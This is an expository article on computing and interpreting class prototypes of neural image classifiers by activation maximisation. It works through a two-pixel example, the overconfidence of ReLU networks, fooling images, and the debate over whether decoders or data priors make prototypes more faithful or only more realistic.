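# Whether class prototypes of neural classifiers can be interpreted without a decoder

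## What a class prototype is and how one is computed

A class prototype is an input, usually an image, that researchers compute from a trained classifier to show what the classifier associates with one of its classes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the prototype of the class "3" is an image, not necessarily one anyone has drawn, for which the classifier outputs a very high probability of "3". Researchers compute prototypes because anyone can look at an image, while the classifier itself is nearly unreadable. Even a small classifier has thousands of learned numbers, and no single number shows which features of a 3 the classifier responds to.

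Prototypes computed in the most direct way often look unnatural, even when the classifier's output is nearly certain. A common remedy is to add a decoder, a separately trained function that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into an image resembling the training data. The prototype then looks realistic, but it depends on the decoder as well as the classifier, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it easier to interpret or only nicer to look at.

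### Pixels, scores and probabilities

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that serves as the standard small test case, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 brightness values and there are ten classes. A neural network processes this list in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values in the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score S for each class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula known as softmax then converts the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one:

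p(c|x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

Only the differences between logits matter in this formula. If the logit for "3" is 10 and the other nine are 0, the probability of "3" is about 0.9996. It is exactly the same if the logit for "3" is 0 and the other nine are −10. So a probability near 1 can come from a lot of evidence for a class or from very little evidence for any other class.

### Activation maximisation

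Training a classifier means adjusting its weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximisation does the reverse: it holds the weights still and adjusts the image. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial on which much of the later discussion builds, give the basic objective for a class c as

maximise over x: log p(c|x) − λ‖x‖²

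The first term is zero when the classifier is completely certain of class c and negative otherwise. In the second, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ is a positive number that the experimenter picks, so the term penalises images with large pixel values. Any such preference added to the search is a prior. This one is weak because it favours images near zero and contains no information about what digits look like.

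1. Freeze the classifier's weights.
2. Start from a blank image or from random noise.
3. Pass the image through the network and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the objective would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Move all the pixels a small step ε in the direction that increases the objective: x ← x + ε(∇log p(c|x) − 2λx).
5. Repeat until the objective barely rises any more, or for a set number of steps.
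6. Display the resulting 784 numbers as a picture.

For softmax probabilities, the gradient in step 4 equals ∇S_c − Σ_k p(k|x)∇S_k. Each step therefore pushes the logit of the chosen class up and the logits of its rivals down, with most of the downward push on the rivals that currently have the highest probability. As p(c|x) approaches one, this expression shrinks towards zero. The penalty then has the larger effect, fading the pixels until the classifier starts to lose certainty. λ determines the balance between the classifier's confidence and the penalty in the final image. Gradient ascent finds only a local optimum, so a different starting image may lead to a different prototype.

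The method and its name come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They applied it to units in the hidden layers of networks trained without labels, so there were no classes to visualise. They rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples, instead of using a penalty. On MNIST they started from nine random images per unit and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With natural-image patches, this was also true at 12 by 12 pixels but not at 20 by 20. Some of the third-layer MNIST patterns looked like "pseudo-digits", but samples drawn from one of the networks, which could also generate data, looked much more like real digits. They remarked that activation maximisation seems to produce features, and that people then have to decide which examples would fit them.

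Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to class outputs. Their network sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and because it had learned from labelled images, they knew which output to maximise. They began with an all-zero image, used the same squared penalty, and added the average training image to the result. They maximised the logit S_c, whereas Montavon and colleagues later used log p(c|x). They chose the logit because, as the arithmetic above shows, a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability and found the pictures less distinct.

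Whether to maximise the logit or the softmax probability is still unsettled. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits, but they mention another possible explanation, that softmax makes the optimisation harder. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a drawback of logits. Maximising the logit for "hartebeest" tends to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", a similar antelope, and the logit for "impala" can even end up higher. Maximising the softmax probability guards against this, so the image shows more of what is particular to the class. Recent work has mostly continued to use logits. For example, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise logits for three convolutional networks and a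 vision transformer, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Two images of the same class from the same network can therefore differ because of the objective alone, which matters when comparing prototypes across papers.

Activation maximisation is also used in feature visualisation, the general practice of synthesising images to show what some unit of a network responds to. A class prototype is a feature visualisation in which the unit is a class output. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) make the same distinction in *Prototype Generation*. Unlike Montavon and colleagues, they also require a prototype to produce activations inside the network close to those that natural images produce.

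### Interpreting a class and explaining a decision

A prototype represents a class as a whole. Montavon and colleagues use the word "interpretation" for mapping an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. They use "explanation" for the features of one input that contributed to the network's decision about it. For example, a picture of what the network associates with "3" is an interpretation, while a heatmap marking the strokes that led the network to classify one scanned digit as a 3 is an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues had already presented both in one paper, which includes class images and "saliency maps" that rank the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on the class score.

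The distinction between the two can be gradual. Montavon and colleagues consider adding to the objective a term that keeps the prototype near a chosen reference image. As this term gets more weight, the prototype moves closer to that image, until it contains no information about the classifier. At that point, they argue, it makes more sense to ask which features of the reference image matter.

Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object that this definition of interpretation runs against ordinary usage, in which people normally start from something concrete, such as an image or a text, and arrive at a meaning. The objection is about vocabulary and does not affect the method, but it draws attention to a step that the definition skips, since someone who sees the prototype still has to work out what it means.

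### The comparison on handwritten digits

The cleanest illustration of the gap between certainty and realism is a small comparison in the 2017 tutorial. Montavon and colleagues took a three-layer network trained on MNIST and computed prototypes for its digit classes with three different priors:

- a simple squared penalty on the distance between the prototype and the average image of the class;
- an expert, which is a model of the data that scores how probable an image is, so that the search favours images that are both probable and strongly classified (the expert here was a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural density model);
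- a two-layer decoder, with the search running over codes in place of pixels and a penalty on the distance from the average code of the class.

The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only those made with the expert or the decoder looked sharp and realistic. On this evidence, the network's confidence does not distinguish convincing digits from unconvincing ones, and the realism came from the added model of the data.

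It is easy to read too much into this result. The judgement of realism rests on looking at one figure, which covers one network on one easy dataset, and Montavon and colleagues report no measurements of realism or ratings by viewers. The simple penalty was also less simple than the λ‖x‖² of the basic objective, because it was centred on the average image of the class instead of a blank image. The average of many handwritten 3s is a blurry 3, so a search held close to it starts with much of the digit already supplied, just as a prototype held close to a reference photograph ends up as the photograph. The comparison is therefore between prototypes computed with a little information about the data and prototypes computed with a lot, and it includes none computed from the classifier alone.

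Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what it might look like. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, they searched for MNIST inputs without a decoder or a class average. For networks of one, two and six layers, they worked backwards from the desired output, adding random components at each layer that the layer's weights cancel out. For two vision transformers, they used a root-finding algorithm from a random start. Every image they show received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Those from the one-layer network bear some resemblance to digits, and the rest look like noise. Because the procedure adds randomness on purpose, these results don't show that ordinary activation maximisation must also end in noise, but they do suggest that the class average substantially shaped the images in the 2017 figure.

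### Realistic, interpretable and faithful

Much of the disagreement about prototypes comes from running together three properties that a picture can have separately.

A prototype is realistic if it resembles the data on which the classifier was trained. For example, if a classifier was trained on scans of handwritten digits, a realistic prototype of "7" could pass for one of those scans.

A prototype is interpretable if a person can make sense of it, even if it isn't realistic. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, "bell pepper" prototypes made with simple priors from a large ImageNet classifier may show several pieces of pepper scattered across the image. No photograph looks like that, but a viewer can still see the shiny green skin and form a reasonable guess about what the network uses.

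A prototype is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier responds to and how the classifier uses it. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a lawn mower in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, which also uses a large ImageNet network. A real photograph of a mower on a lawn cannot show whether the network responds to the grass. They argue that if a synthesised prototype of "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the network has learned to use it. That holds if the grass appeared because of the classifier. If a decoder added it because mowers usually stand on lawns, the same picture would be realistic and easy to interpret but not faithful.

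In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly separate the faithfulness of an interpretation of a language system from its "plausibility", meaning how convincing it is to people. They warn that human judgements of quality measure only plausibility. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits prototypes because a picture can be accurate about a pepper's skin but misleading about its shape.

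### Three views on the remedy

Some researchers add a decoder to restrict the search to images that look natural. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the search needs this restriction because there are so many possible images that an unconstrained search finds ones that excite a unit without resembling anything it learned to detect. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a modern text-to-image model to draw prototypes for a frozen classifier, though for its internal channels rather than its classes. Other researchers prefer to interpret the prototype without a decoder. Olah and colleagues grant that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but caution that it may then be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the prior. Tagade and Rumbelow accordingly use only light constraints, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring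 pixels, and check the result against activations inside the network. A third view is that the problem lies in the classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found that plain maximisation often gives meaningless-looking images for standard ImageNet networks and recognisable ones for networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. They tested units in the layer just before the class outputs, so their result bears on class prototypes only indirectly. A more drastic change is to use a prototype network, which classifies an input by measuring its distance to prototypes learned during training. Some of these networks, such as the one in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025), still need a decoder to turn those prototypes into pictures.

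## Why a classifier can be certain of an image that looks unrealistic

Softmax makes a digit classifier's ten probabilities add up to one for any input, even television static, and none of them stands for "this is not a digit". A probability of 0.99 for "3" therefore doesn't measure how likely anyone is to come across such an image.

Training does not prevent a classifier from being certain of an unrealistic image. The usual training loss is the average of −log p(y|x) over the training set, where x is an image and y is its label, so it depends only on the classifier's output at the training images. If those images are scanned digits, two classifiers that give the same output for every digit have the same loss, even if they disagree completely about static. The loss also has no term for p(x), the probability of the image itself. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and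 Clune, 2014) gives this as its leading explanation for confident classifications of unrecognisable images. A model that learns only p(y|x) can assign a class a much larger region of input space than its examples occupy. A model of images and labels together would also supply p(x), so one could discount a confident label wherever p(x) is low.

A strange image can therefore get a probability of 0.99 in two ways. The probability may be correct because the image is unlikely under the chosen class but even less likely under every other class. Or the classifier may be extrapolating to a region of inputs where training never tested it. An example with only two pixels shows the first case on its own.

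### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose each image has two pixels, with brightness measured relative to a medium grey, so values can be negative. Within each class, the pixels follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, as they might if changes in lighting brightened or darkened both together. The average image is (0, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0.5) for class 1, and the classes are equally common.

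The best possible classifier compares the two densities at x. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, so the quadratic terms cancel and the difference between the two logits is linear:

S(x) = w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹μ₁ and b = −½ μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁

Here μ₁ is the class 1 mean, and the class 0 mean drops out because it is zero. The inverse of Σ has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it, which gives

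w = (0.55, −0.40) / 0.19 ≈ (2.89, −2.11) and b ≈ −0.92

The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−S(x))). At the class 1 mean, which is the most typical image of class 1, S is 0.92 and the probability is only 0.72 because the classes overlap heavily.

To compute the prototype, take the basic objective, log p(1|x) − λ‖x‖². Its gradient is zero where

(1 − p)w = 2λx

so for any λ the prototype is a multiple of the weight vector. With λ at about 0.0041 the multiple is 0.5, and the prototype is about (1.45, −1.05). The table compares it with the class mean and with an image twice as far out in the same direction. The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which count standard deviations and allow for the correlation: moving both pixels the same way covers little distance, and moving them in opposite ways covers a lot.

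| Image | Pixel values | Probability of class 1 | Distance from class 1 mean | Distance from class 0 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 mean | (1, 0.5) | 0.72 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Prototype | (1.45, −1.05) | 0.996 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Prototype doubled | (2.89, −2.11) | 0.999993 | 10.1 | 11.2 |

Only about one class 1 image in 26,000 lies as far from the class mean as the prototype does. The probability of 0.996 is still correct, because the prototype is even farther from class 0, and the density of class 1 at that point is about 240 times that of class 0. The search also worked correctly, since it found the objective's only maximum, at (1.45, −1.05). Montavon and colleagues describe the same outcome in general terms, explaining that when the prior is too weak, the search can find optima far from the data, and the prototype then does not truly represent the class.

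The prototype is also misleading about pixel two, which is dark in the prototype but on average brighter in class 1 than in class 0. Someone who took the prototype for a typical class 1 image would wrongly conclude that this pixel tends to be darker in class 1.

The prototype does reveal that the classifier uses pixel two to cancel noise. Pixel one may be bright because of the class or because of the lighting, and pixel two helps to separate these causes because the lighting affects it almost as much. When pixel one has value x₁, pixel two averages 0.9x₁ in class 0 and 0.9x₁ − 0.4 in class 1, so once pixel one is known, a darker pixel two is evidence for class 1. Using both pixels raises the best possible accuracy from 69 per cent with pixel one alone to 75 per cent.

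### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when interpreting classifiers of brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the weights that extract a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each measurement. People commonly mistake filters for patterns, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who did so could cut in the wrong place.

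Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the other records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains no signal. In a Gaussian example closer to the two pixels above, the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel's correlation with the class label is 0.04, but using it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

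The reason is that a filter has two jobs, to amplify the signal and to suppress everything else, and a single weight mixes them. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even the sign of a weight doesn't show whether a channel is positively or negatively related to the class. For linear models they also prove how to get from one to the other. With a single output, the pattern a is proportional to the covariance of the data times the weights:

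a ∝ Σₓw

In the two-pixel example, this turns (2.89, −2.11) back into a multiple of (1, 0.5), the difference between the class means, so pixel two has the expected sign. Weights and pattern have the same direction if the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated. The prototype in the example is a multiple of the weights, so it is a filter, although it has the form of an image.

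In statistics, a suppressor such as x₂ is a variable that is unrelated to the class on its own but improves predictions by removing noise from a variable that is related. Pixel two is only partly a suppressor, because it is also weakly related to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in photographs. A classifier that corrects for lighting has to respond to it, so a prototype may contain patches of light or dark that belong to no object.

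Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to call a suppressor important. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-feature classifier whose second feature contains only noise. The optimal weight on that feature is non-zero whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, but its value in the pattern is zero. Most of the explanation methods they examined assign the feature some importance. Wilming and colleagues consider this a flaw because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class.

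That standard is better suited to learning about the data than to judging a prototype, which is meant to show what the classifier does. Wilming and colleagues criticise one method that shuffles a feature across the examples and measures how much accuracy drops. But if shuffling the noise feature lowers accuracy, the classifier was using that feature. A prototype that includes a suppressor is therefore faithful to the classifier in this respect, even though it doesn't resemble the class.

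The conversion from weights to patterns works only for linear models. Haufe and colleagues say that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret, and a deep network has no single weight vector to convert.

### Why deep networks stay confident far from the data

In the table, doubling the prototype raised the probability from 0.996 to 0.999993 while moving the image to ten standard deviations from its class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for deep networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common choice for the nonlinear function between layers. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, for almost every input x, the probability of some class approaches 1 as one multiplies x by a larger and larger number α.

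The proof takes four steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off, and with a given set of units on, the whole network is linear. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are Vx + a for some fixed matrix V and vector a.
2. As α grows, αx travels along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
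3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. For almost every x, one class has the largest v_k·x, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem requires only that no two rows of V are identical in the region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. The class with the largest slope in that direction wins, though it may have nothing to do with the image. The region may contain no training examples, in which case the probability is pure extrapolation.

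Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident networks, divides all the logits by a constant. Confidence still approaches 1, but more slowly. Hein and colleagues also show that not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, the logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on training examples. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

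Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested what happens within the range. They scaled up random noise until an MNIST network assigned 99.9 per cent confidence to some digit, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. The typical scaling factor was only 1.5, and the network still assigned more than 95 per cent confidence to some digit for 98.7 per cent of the resulting images.

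On smoothed noise images, the same network's highest class probability averaged only 0.46. But when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose to 1.00. None of the images they show from this search has any digit-like structure. So a digit classifier is not confident about most noise, but a search can find a meaningless image that it classifies with high confidence close to almost any starting point, and activation maximisation is such a search.

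### Fooling images on handwritten digits

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had run a larger search of this kind in 2014. Their digit classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with an error rate of 0.94 per cent on MNIST. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which did not need the classifier's gradients. It stored the best image found so far for each digit and repeatedly altered one of these images at random. It replaced any digit's stored image when the classifier gave the altered image a higher probability of being that digit.

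Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two ways of describing an image. In the direct version, each of the 784 pixels was a separate number, starting from random noise. In fewer than 50 generations, every run had found, for each of the ten digits, an image that the classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. These images look like static. In the indirect version, a small network computed each pixel's brightness from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used this encoding to evolve recognisable pictures, and the researchers hoped it would produce recognisable digits. It produced abstract patterns of strokes and bars, which the classifier labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.99 per cent.

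They then tried to fix the problem through training. They put 6,000 of the patterned images into an eleventh class for fooling images, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it, adding 1,000 more to the class each round. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the latest network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. This fits the argument about the training loss, since each round corrected the network on and near the added images but left the rest of the input space as unconstrained as before.

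The larger network they tested, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, was harder to fool. Its median confidence was 22 per cent for static-like images and 88 per cent for patterned ones. One round of retraining cut its median confidence in patterned images to 12 per cent. They suspect that retraining worked better on AlexNet because such patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

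They also repeated the gradient-based method of Simonyan and colleagues on the ImageNet network, maximising the softmax probability. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognisable, but the network classified them with 99.99 per cent confidence. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the confidence. The same procedure can therefore produce both fooling images and class prototypes, and how natural they look depends largely on the prior, such as this penalty.

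### Whether newer networks or calibration remove the effect

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one pixel at random, and keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

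| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-like images, original search length | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Static-like images, longer search | 99.9% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Patterned images, longer search | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| One pixel at a time | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

The low figure for static in 2014 was therefore mostly due to how long the search ran. The transformer, the newest of the three, was the easiest to fool with static. The one-pixel search changed less than 4 per cent of the black canvas to produce its final images. On MNIST, the same search brought a LeNet to 99.7 per cent confidence after changing about a fifth of the pixels.

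Retraining with an extra class for fooling images helped only ResNet-50 on static-like images, where the figure fell from 80 to 3 per cent. The one-pixel search, with three times as many steps, still reached at least 97 per cent on all three networks. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which is a weak form of the remedy. Their results show that the effect survived one change of architecture, but ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so the results do not show how the largest recent models behave.

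Better calibration does not help either, because researchers measure it over groups of images. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images to which it assigns a probability of 90 per cent, it is right about 90 per cent of the time. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs that a network already classified correctly, taken from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour images in ten classes. The search kept the correct class probable while keeping each image at least a set distance from the original, and Borji increased this minimum distance in steps. At the largest distances, the network still gave the original class a probability of about 1.0. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85 per cent on the original photographs to 8 per cent on altered ones.

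The network's measured calibration error on these images was approximately zero because it was certain of its predictions and they were correct according to the original photographs' labels. Two standard checks that use only the network's outputs to detect unusual inputs flagged none of the images. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small harmful changes to their inputs, made no difference to Borji's procedure.

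Training can reduce this overconfidence by penalizing confidence on images far from the data. Hein and colleagues trained an MNIST network to give all ten digits equal probability on noise images and on the nearby images that it classified most confidently. When they searched around noise for such images, the network's average confidence was 0.16, compared with 1.00 for an ordinary network, while its error on real digits was only slightly higher, at 0.66 per cent compared with 0.51. The method works on the kinds of images included in training, and it helped much less on handwritten letters, which resemble digits. Average confidence on those was still 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary network.

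### Two readings of an odd prototype

Suppose the prototype of "3" consists of a few disconnected strokes. This may be an artefact of the search. The classifier may well have learned the overall shape of a 3, but a search that changes pixels independently raises the classifier's score more by adding local details than by drawing a coherent figure. Alternatively, the prototype may be accurate, and the classifier may recognise a 3 by a few strokes in the right places. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues raise this question about the scattered pieces of bell pepper and leave it open.

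Some of the fooling images support the view that such images show what the network has learned about a class. The patterned images for "1" tend to have vertical bars and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half, and similar features appeared in 50 further runs. Two MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 46 per cent of the images evolved for one of them, and for 27 per cent both were more than 99 per cent confident, which is far too much agreement for accidental noise. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of repeated elements and found that confidence often fell a little. They conclude that such networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of objects. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that extra copies often raise the score, which could be true even if the network uses overall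 shape to classify real photographs.

Other results suggest that the search strongly influences the resulting image. Borji also applied the procedure to MNIST, starting from real digits, and changed them by about as much as the content of the image itself. The network remained certain, and a second network with a different architecture still assigned the right digit to about 94 per cent of the results. Images that look like static can make a digit classifier just as certain. Many very different images therefore produce equal certainty, and the starting point partly determines which of them a researcher sees.

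Speech gives a more extreme case. Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, computed prototypes for a classifier of 35 spoken commands. The classifier assigned 96.8 per cent of the prototypes made without a decoder to the intended class, but a second classifier with the same design and training data did so for only 7.6 per cent, where guessing would give about 3. With a decoder, the figures were 92.1 and 67.5 per cent. Most of what the undecoded prototypes contained was therefore peculiar to one trained network. They reveal little about what spoken commands have in common, but they can still be faithful, since a prototype should show the peculiarities of its own classifier.

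Both readings can also be true of the same prototype. In the two-pixel example, the minus sign on pixel two correctly reflects how the classifier uses that pixel, but the size of the values comes from λ. The prototype combines a bright pixel one with a dark pixel two, which real images almost never do, because the search can set each pixel separately. Someone who saw only the finished prototype could not tell which features reflect the classifier and which come from λ or the search. They could check the minus sign by darkening pixel two slightly in real images, which would raise the probability of class 1.

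## The case for adding a decoder or a model of the data

Researchers who add a decoder start from the requirement that an interpretation be in a domain people can make sense of. Montavon and colleagues exclude word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, and data with undocumented features. An image of static technically meets the domain requirement, since it is an array of pixels like any photograph, but defenders of decoders also require that people can interpret the image itself. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues grant that confident classifications of unrecognisable images are intriguing and matter for security. But they argue that an image nobody can interpret does little to show what a unit is for, so the search should be limited to images people can interpret, such as those resembling the training set.

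### The most likely input of a class

One way to do this is to replace the penalty on pixel size with an expert, a model that assigns a density p(x) to every image. The objective becomes

maximise over x: log p(c|x) + log p(x)

Bayes' rule shows what this search finds. The density of image x among the images of class c is

p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c)

and taking logarithms gives

log p(x|c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

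The last term depends only on how common the class is, so it is the same for every image. The image that maximises the objective therefore maximises p(x|c), which makes it the most likely input of the class. Maximising log p(c|x) alone instead finds the input most certain to get the label c.

In the two-pixel example, replacing the squared penalty with the true density of the data as the expert moves the prototype of class 1 from far outside the data to the class mean. The classifier gives the class mean a probability of only 0.72, so the most likely input of a class need not be one that the classifier is certain about.

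The squared penalty is a crude prior over images. Up to a constant, −λ‖x‖² is the logarithm of a Gaussian density in which every pixel varies independently with variance 1/(2λ). At the example's λ of 0.0041, this density gives each pixel a standard deviation of about 11, when the real value is about 1, and ignores the correlation of 0.9 between pixels. On this reading, searching without an explicit prior amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues make this point in the survey, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a prototype found without a decoder is free of assumptions.

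The derivation requires both terms to be correct. In practice, p(c|x) comes from the trained classifier and p(x) from a trained expert, so the search finds the most likely input under the two models combined. A mistake in the classifier can still show up in the prototype if the expert does not outweigh it. The expert can also hide a real property of the classifier. In the two-pixel example, the classifier uses pixel two with a negative sign, but the class mean does not show this.

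### Searching over codes

An accurate density model of photographs is hard to learn and may be hard to maximise. A decoder avoids both problems because it never has to compute a density. It is a function g that turns a code z, usually drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution, into an image g(z). The search then runs over codes:

maximise over z: log p(c|g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The best code z* gives the prototype x* = g(z*). Each step of the search uses both networks, with their weights frozen:

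1. Decode the current code into an image.
2. Pass the image through the classifier and compute the gradient of log p(c|x), which has one number for each pixel.
3. Pass these numbers backwards through the decoder, which combines them into one number for each entry of the code.
4. Subtract the gradient of the penalty, 2λz, and move the code a small step in the resulting direction.

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 4 is

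J(z)ᵀ ∇ₓ log p(c|x) − 2λz, evaluated at x = g(z)

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. This matrix restricts the search. A digit image has 784 pixels, but if its code has 20 entries, the image can change in at most 20 directions at any point, and the search loses any part of the classifier's gradient that lies outside them.

Suppose a decoder for the two-pixel images takes a single number z as its code and gives both pixels that brightness, so that g(z) = (z, z). The classifier's logit rises by 2.89 for each unit of brightness in pixel one and falls by 2.11 for each unit in pixel two. Increasing z brightens both pixels at once, so the logit rises by about 0.8 per unit of z, and the search moves towards brighter images. It cannot reach an image with a bright pixel one and a dark pixel two, because no code decodes to that image.

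The penalty on z favours probable codes, but Montavon and colleagues point out that a probable code need not decode to a probable image. For example, a decoder for sevens might turn negative values of one code entry into a plain 7 and positive values into a 7 with a crossbar. The most probable value, zero, is where the decoder switches between the two styles, so it may decode to a 7 with a half-faded bar that nobody would write. Such images are rare because only a tiny range of codes produces them. Optimizing the code-space objective therefore does not, in general, find the most likely input of the class, and the Bayes derivation supports the objective only loosely.

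Improbable codes can also make the decoder fail. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, searched the compressed code space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, for codes that activate features inside the model itself. Most codes used to train its decoder had values between −3 and 3, and values outside this range decoded to oversaturated, overexposed pictures. They added penalties to keep the codes in range, but on every channel they used for tuning, the search still collapsed into high-frequency noise unless it started from an image in which they had already amplified the feature. This differs from searching for a class prototype because the model they studied takes codes as its input, but it shows that searching codes instead of pixels doesn't by itself ensure recognisable images.

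### The first prototypes from a deep generator

The MNIST comparison in the 2017 tutorial used a small decoder of this kind. The idea came from Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 were the first to search the codes of a deep image generator to find images that strongly activate neurons in another network. They mainly studied CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to rebuild a photograph from its code, the 4,096 numbers that CaffeNet's sixth layer computes for it. They trained it to make the rebuilt image match the original pixel by pixel, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and be indistinguishable from a real photograph to another network. Nguyen and colleagues then searched for a code whose image gave a high logit for the chosen class, with a very small penalty on the code's magnitude. They also clipped each entry to a range typical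 of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

The results looked more realistic than those of any earlier method, with natural colours and often a single, complete object. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers, where each number describes a small patch, gave repeated fragments. Codes from the later, fully connected layers gave coherent objects, probably because each number there draws on the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues took these objects as evidence against their earlier suggestion that such networks learn mostly local features. That conclusion depends on how much of the objects' structure came from the generator.

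Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty, the number of steps and the step size with a random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They justified this by saying that interpretable pictures were the goal, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Their images were best when the target was CaffeNet or another network with the same architecture, including one trained to recognise places instead of objects. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet, whose architecture is further from CaffeNet's, though Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out that greater depth made the search harder. Either way, the fact that one network's prototypes are clearer than another's is poor evidence that it has learned clearer concepts.

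The best argument for these pictures is that researchers have used them to find faults that they then confirmed. In one case from the survey, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still described a bird. In another case, the frames of a synthesised video were not in a coherent order, which suggested that an activity-recognition network ignored frame order. Shuffling the frames of real videos barely changed its answers. Neither network was a plain image classifier, but the same procedure would work for one. Researchers could form a hypothesis from a readable picture and test it on real images.

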